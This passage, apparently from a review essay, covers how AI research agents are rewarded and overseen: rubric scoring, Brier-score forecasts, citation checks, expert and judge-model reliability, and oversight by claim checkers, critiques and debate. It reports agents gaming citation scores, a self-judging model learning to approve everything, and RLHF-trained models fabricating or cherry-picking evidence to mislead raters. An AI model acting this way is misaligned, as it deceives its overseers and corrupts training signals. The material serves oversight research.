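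Deleting a criterion on which all of an agent's reports score alike has no immediate effect on training, because a criterion that adds the same amount to every report cancels out when the group method subtracts the mean. For example, if none of the reports notices that ten articles describe one study, they all score 0 on that criterion and the program deletes it. This could introduce bias later, if a report does notice and the criterion is gone. Shao's method has two protections against this, since the initial criteria are permanent and GPT-4.1 can write a deleted criterion again when reports begin to differ. Neither this method nor an answer key can reward a skill that the agent never shows. Yang and colleagues met the same limit with their altered collections and needed demonstrations to overcome it.

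Agents can also exploit criteria. When DR Tulu began copying retrieved text to raise its citation score, negative criteria could penalise the habit. This works only for tricks that the model writing the criteria can identify. Exploitation is much worse if training can change the judge. Dash and colleagues trained a model that graded its own answers and tested it on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions. Within 400 steps, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while its reward rose because it had learned to approve almost everything. Extra training on correctly labelled judgements, with a penalty for indiscriminate approval, reduced the problem. With checklist rewards from a learned judge, the best gain on IFEval was 11.1 points. Dash and colleagues could detect the failure because a program supplied the true score, and no such program exists for reports.

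Even without such a collapse, the reward can be a poor guide to an agent's performance. Shao and colleagues found that the version of their agent with the highest training reward didn't necessarily do best on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. They suspect that agents adapt to what their particular judge scores highly. Zhu and colleagues' agent stopped improving after roughly one pass through its 9,000 training questions, and sometimes got worse.

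The benchmarks have a related weakness, because they too rely on rubrics and judge models. *QUEST* trains on the same four headings that DeepResearch Bench uses for scoring: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A higher score on that benchmark could reflect better reports or a closer fit to the headings. The gains of DR Tulu and the RubricEM agent on short-answer questions are more convincing, because those tests have answer keys and the gains can't come from writing in a style the judge model favors. They show that rubric training improves search, but not how much it improves the weighing of evidence. The most direct test of weighing is the one with fixed documents and conflicting sources, where the handling of conflict improved very little.

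Based on current evidence, rubrics reduce the bias, and what remains comes from the choice and scoring of criteria rather than the choice of questions. This is still an improvement because a developer can add a criterion about conflicting studies to a rubric, but not to an answer key that contains only a name.

### Judgements that acquire an answer

Some questions that require weighing evidence have an answer that can be withheld from the agent. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and combines them by a stated method. A developer could hide the review, leave the studies in the collection and reward the agent for coming close to the reviewers' result. If the reviewers found the evidence insufficient, the developer would reward the agent for abstaining. Xiao and colleagues used medical reviews in a related way for testing, but not for training. An agent trained on reviews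 would also learn the reviewers' mistakes, and on the live web it might find or remember the review.

Forecasts acquire answers when the event happens. If an agent gives a probability *q* and the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, a common reward is

1 − (*q* − *o*)²

If the true probability is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is highest when the stated probability *q* equals *p*. When the true probability is 60%, the agent's expected reward is 0.76 if it says 60% and 0.60 if it says 100%. This reward is as easy to compute as exact match, but it favours honest uncertainty over a confident guess. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that the way the group method scales rewards can undo that advantage.

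Forecasts are also a noisy way to teach an agent to weigh evidence, because a sound judgement often scores worse than a lucky one. If the true chance is 60%, an agent that says 60% beats one that says 70% by an average Brier score difference of only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. It takes around 100 questions for the expected advantage to equal one standard error. Many disputed questions also have no outcome that would settle them. An agent could forecast next year's teenage employment in a state that raises its minimum wage, but the actual figure wouldn't show what employment would have been without the increase.

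## What human and model raters can verify in a research report

Most questions that call for a report have no reference answer, so a person or a judge model has to read the report and judge its quality. Nakano and colleagues faced this problem with WebGPT in 2021 and relied on the quotations the agent had saved. They explain that raters find it much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that raters agree more often because the procedure is clearer.

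Nakano's team warned that if reward depends on raters' approval, a model is rewarded for quoting whatever raters find convincing, even when the quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The team saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

WebGPT's developers suspected that it invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly because raters struggled to spot subtle errors. WebGPT's inventions were mostly subtle, such as mistakes in paraphrasing a source or combining several. The developers also feared that citations would make answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much, but they didn't measure this effect.

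### What a citation check covers

Later benchmarks automated the comparison of claims with sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) extracts the claims from a report, scores how well each cited source supports its claim, and gives the average score and the share of claims with full support. The share is useful because a middling average could mean that every source gives partial support, or that half give full support and half give none.

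These checks find errors. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, 10% to 20% of agents' claims could not be verified from their citations. One report gave February 2024 as the date when the UK competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace. The cited government page covers the right case but gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. A citation check catches both errors, although only the first gives the reader a false fact.

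Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own. *DEER* (2025) sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against outside evidence. These three are claims with a citation and two types of uncited claim that a program traces back to earlier citations in the report. The other three types are structural, internal to the report or otherwise unverifiable, so they are not checked against outside evidence. A sentence such as "taken together, these studies suggest a small effect" could easily fall into this group, although it may be the one the reader most wants to rely on.

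Longer reports also give readers more to check. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures of 111 citations at 81% accuracy for Google's research agent and 31 at 90% for Perplexity's. Google's list probably contains much more good evidence, but it also contains over 20 inaccurate citations, compared with about three in Perplexity's.

### How well experts check claims

The *DeepFact* team measured how reliably experts judge the claims in research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. The specialists judged claims the team had selected for importance and risk, and knew their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

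About a quarter of the claims were these hidden tests. For most of them, the team took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error of a kind agents make, such as a misattributed source, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the 143 contained a planted error, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The experts must have accepted at least 33 of the altered claims, or 56 if they judged all the sound ones correctly.

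These experts were checking factual claims in their own fields and had a financial reason to be careful. The errors were deliberate, so the experts might miss natural errors at a different rate. Natural errors were also common. After several rounds of review, 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported. The share in a whole report would probably be lower, because the team had picked risky claims.

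Checking the benchmark's 944 claims also took more than 400 hours of expert work, including later reviews, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours to check, although an agent might write it in half an hour. A reader with two hours could check about five. If one decisive claim out of the 200 is false, checking five at random would find it 2.5% of the time.

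Experts also disagree with each other. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, had experts judge whether claims were factual and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The experts reached an alpha of 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reasons they recorded showed that most disagreements came from how strictly they applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. For example, one expert might accept "most economists" as a description of a 55% survey result, while another might consider it misleading. Clearer instructions could settle many of these disagreements, but it is much harder to write instructions for how much weight a minimum-wage study deserves.

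### Training on human approval

Raters' mistakes matter more when their approval becomes a training reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against one of two reward models. One predicted how people judged answers to this kind of question, and the other predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. They then showed 35 people the passage, the question and the argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right. In a separate programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

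| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

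Approval rose while the models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The raters said the trained model picked out or fabricated supporting evidence, and made arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle errors about causes. This closely matches what Nakano and colleagues feared.

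The time limit made the task very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. Even before training, they did only slightly better than chance. Raters with more time would probably catch more errors, but few people can spend 25 minutes on every claim in a report.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their trained models. A method that detects planted deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training.

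These results support the use of answer keys, because convincing writing doesn't change whether an answer matches the key. A developer who uses human approval instead can cover open-ended questions, but also rewards the agent for sounding right.

### How judge models fail

Judge models cost much less than experts, but they make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues had nine annotators judge 303 reports against criteria written by people, then compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially met" was also an option. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. However, part of the drop comes from simply having a third verdict, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally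 common verdicts and about 0.33 with three.

Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by up to four points. When a language model expanded the criteria instead, agreement on the two-verdict scale fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. This is a reason for caution about rubric training that relies on model-written criteria, although the model in this test was rewriting good human criteria, not writing new ones from search results.

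The judge in *NewsBench* was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one, and it marked as unsupported some claims that experts considered valid. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent could lose reward for accurate statements and learn to avoid claims that are hard to confirm.

Giving a judge its own tools should help, since it can then look up the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such judges still suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They ran each judge three times on a completed task and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a false note stating that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict with confidence. They counted how often the note overturned a correct verdict:

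| Judge | Web research answers | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 36% |

One research answer listed five East Asian string instruments on display at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one of them a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge passed the answer in two of three runs, reasoning in one of them that the difference was minor. When it was also given a note saying that the answer was incomplete, it consulted the same pages, found the same fact and failed the answer in all three runs.

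In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note anyway. More investigation doesn't appear to prevent reversals, because the judges reversed more often in runs with more steps. That is only a correlation, and difficult cases may produce both long investigations and reversals.

On web research answers, it was easier to make judges reject good work than accept bad work. Notes claiming failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, while notes claiming success overturned 14%. Across all tasks, even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 11% of verdicts. In practice, a judge can encounter such remarks in a reviewer's comment or an earlier screening model's verdict. Telling Sonnet to ignore previous reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but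 also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%.

Brown and colleagues suggest that narrow checks, such as running a fixed set of tests, may be less prone to bias because they leave less room to reinterpret the evidence. This is their interpretation, since they didn't measure how verifiable each task was, and the table supports it only weakly. The software fixes had executable tests, but only Sonnet was clearly more resistant to bias on them than on web research, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. Sonnet had also written the fixes it was judging, which may have made it less likely to fail them.

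### Checking a report claim by claim

Scalable oversight means methods by which people can supervise work that they could not reliably check unaided. One proposal is to split a report into claims, have a model search for evidence on each, and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. The *DeepFact* team compared several programs that do this, all running on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims that it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
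|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

SAFE breaks a text into small facts and compares each with extracts from search results. It rejected most supported claims because the support for a research claim is often spread across a document. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim, often just because a source was on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own program, reads the whole report for context, looks for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each one. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the team had revised the benchmark's answers partly in response to the program's earlier verdicts.

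Checking 200 claims at $1.16 each costs $232, far less than 85 hours of expert time would cost. But if the claims were as difficult as those in the benchmark, the checker would still misjudge about 33 of them, so people need to know which ones to recheck.

Disagreement between judges can help raters find errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors. One was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Among claims that a second judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random sample.

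These rates and the paper's overall error estimate of 3.2% imply that the judges disputed only about 4% of the accepted claims, but these contained roughly a third of the errors. Reviewing disputed claims first is therefore very efficient, but it misses most of the errors, which are in claims where both judges agree. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five errors. Medical guidelines also give a clearer standard than most research literature.

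A more basic limit of claim-by-claim checking is that it can't examine what a report leaves out. A minimum-wage report can be accurate in every claim and still omit six studies that disagree with the four it cites. A checker that searches the wider literature, as DeepFact-Eval does, could reject an explicit statement that economists agree. But it would find nothing to reject if the report only described the four studies and left readers to infer that economists agree.

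### Model-written critiques

A second proposal is to have a model criticise the report and a person decide which criticisms are right. The model can point out omissions as well as errors, and the person only has to assess its objections instead of finding every problem alone.

The *DeepFact* team tested a similar procedure. After the experts had judged the claims alone, an agent judged them too. Wherever it disagreed, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the expert decided whether to change the original one. The paper's percentages for the first round correspond to these numbers of test claims:

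| Before the review | Claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts had been right on 87 claims and the agent on 104. Together they were right on 115, or 80.4%. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised the experts' accuracy to 90.9%. All three rounds took about half as much expert time as the original checking. No control group rechecked the claims without help, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

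The last row shows the method's main weakness. When the expert and the agent made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to review, so the error remained. Stronger agents reduced such errors in later rounds, but a critic trained on the same kind of data as the report's author might miss many of the same mistakes.

Critics that object too often can also do harm. The experts accepted 80% of the agent's correct objections and 17% of its incorrect ones. Assuming those rates held elsewhere and wrongly rejecting a claim was as bad as wrongly accepting one, critiques would help only if the critic made fewer than about 4.6 incorrect objections for every correct one.

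Suppose 20 of a report's 200 claims are false and the reader initially believes all 200. The benchmark scores imply that SAFE would flag about 16 of the false claims and 107 of the true ones. The reader would correct 13 errors but reject 19 true claims, and so end up slightly worse off. DeepFact-Eval would flag about 15 false claims and 21 true ones, and the reader would correct 12 errors while rejecting about four true claims. A critic must therefore be fairly accurate to help even an expert.

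The wording of a critique may matter when the reader is a model. In another test by Brown and colleagues, when a note said that certain errors were present, Sonnet added 46% to 65% of the error types it had not already marked. When the note asked it to verify them, Sonnet added only 22% to 24%. A critic may therefore bias the judge less by asking it to check for a missing study than by declaring the report incomplete.

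### Debate over the evidence

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in 2018, as a remedy for selective citation. Two models argue opposite sides of a claim, presenting evidence and responding to each other. A judge then decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner.

Debate is designed to expose omissions. If one model cites the four studies that find job losses, its opponent can win by producing the six that don't, or by showing that ten of the cited articles describe the same study. The judge only has to compare the evidence the two sides present, not find it. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, raters saw an argument for only one answer, so nobody had a reason to point out what the model had left out.

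The *DeepFact* reviews partly indicate how well experts judge competing evidence. In the first round, the experts compared their own earlier reasoning with the agent's on 63 disputed claims and ended with the right verdict on 51, or 81%. They would have scored 63% by always adopting the agent's verdict. But neither side had been trained to win, and the experts were judging a dispute in which they had already taken a position. Training could make both sides more persuasive without making the judge better at recognising the truth.

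Two debaters can also miss the same study, or both prefer not to mention it. Another problem arises when the evidence doesn't settle the question. If one model has to argue that the minimum wage reduces employment and the other that it doesn't, neither gains by admitting uncertainty. Researchers could instead have them debate a claim such as "the available studies clearly show job losses", so that one side would win by showing that the evidence is mixed.

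### Whether agents outgrow their raters first in judgement

These results suggest a risk in rewarding only what an answer key can check. As agents improve at finding facts, they write longer reports with more sources, but their errors in weighing those sources go uncorrected. Raters might then lose the ability to supervise agents, starting in the areas where no reward had ever corrected them. This could happen even if the agents' judgement never improved, because longer reports with more sources are harder to check.

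The evidence supports part of this argument, since experts already struggle with long reports and training on approval can make errors harder to notice. It is less clear where raters would fall behind first. The experts in the *DeepFact* study failed on factual claims, the kind that training with answer keys rewards, so raters can fall behind there too. But researchers could measure those failures and reduce them. When raters judge how a report weighs conflicting studies, they often have no correct answer to compare with, so they could fall behind without anyone noticing.

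Strong fact-finding could also make supervision easier. DeepFact-Eval reached 72.5% accuracy with Qwen3-32B and 87.2% with GPT-5, so better models can make better checkers. Brown and colleagues describe an answer that claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the page with the list was blocked. One judge assumed the claim was true. Another, given a note that the answer was incomplete, found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list. Persistent searching is the skill that short-answer training teaches best, and a critic needs it to find studies that a report has left out.

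The same training could also weaken a critic. An agent that has learned to always give an answer may declare a claim true or false when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer who wants to use short-answer agents as critics would therefore have reason to reward them for abstaining, even if they never write reports.

Short-answer tasks are also useful for testing oversight. In the experiments on experts, approval and biased judges, researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers. The same approach could be used to test whether raters notice omissions. Suppose researchers write ten short studies, four that find job losses and six that don't, and prepare two reports. One report describes all ten studies and the other describes only the four, but every sentence in both is true. Raters would see one report and, either alone or with help from a claim checker, a critic or a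 debate, judge whether it represents the evidence fairly.

A claim checker limited to the report's own statements should help very little in this test, but a critic or debater with access to all ten studies could help a lot. If the critic or debater didn't help, developers would have good reason to doubt that method on real literature. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works there, because real studies also differ in quality and experts disagree about how much that matters. The researchers should also train an agent to win the raters' approval under each method and then repeat the test, because raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues did much worse once the model had been trained to score well on a prediction of their judgements.
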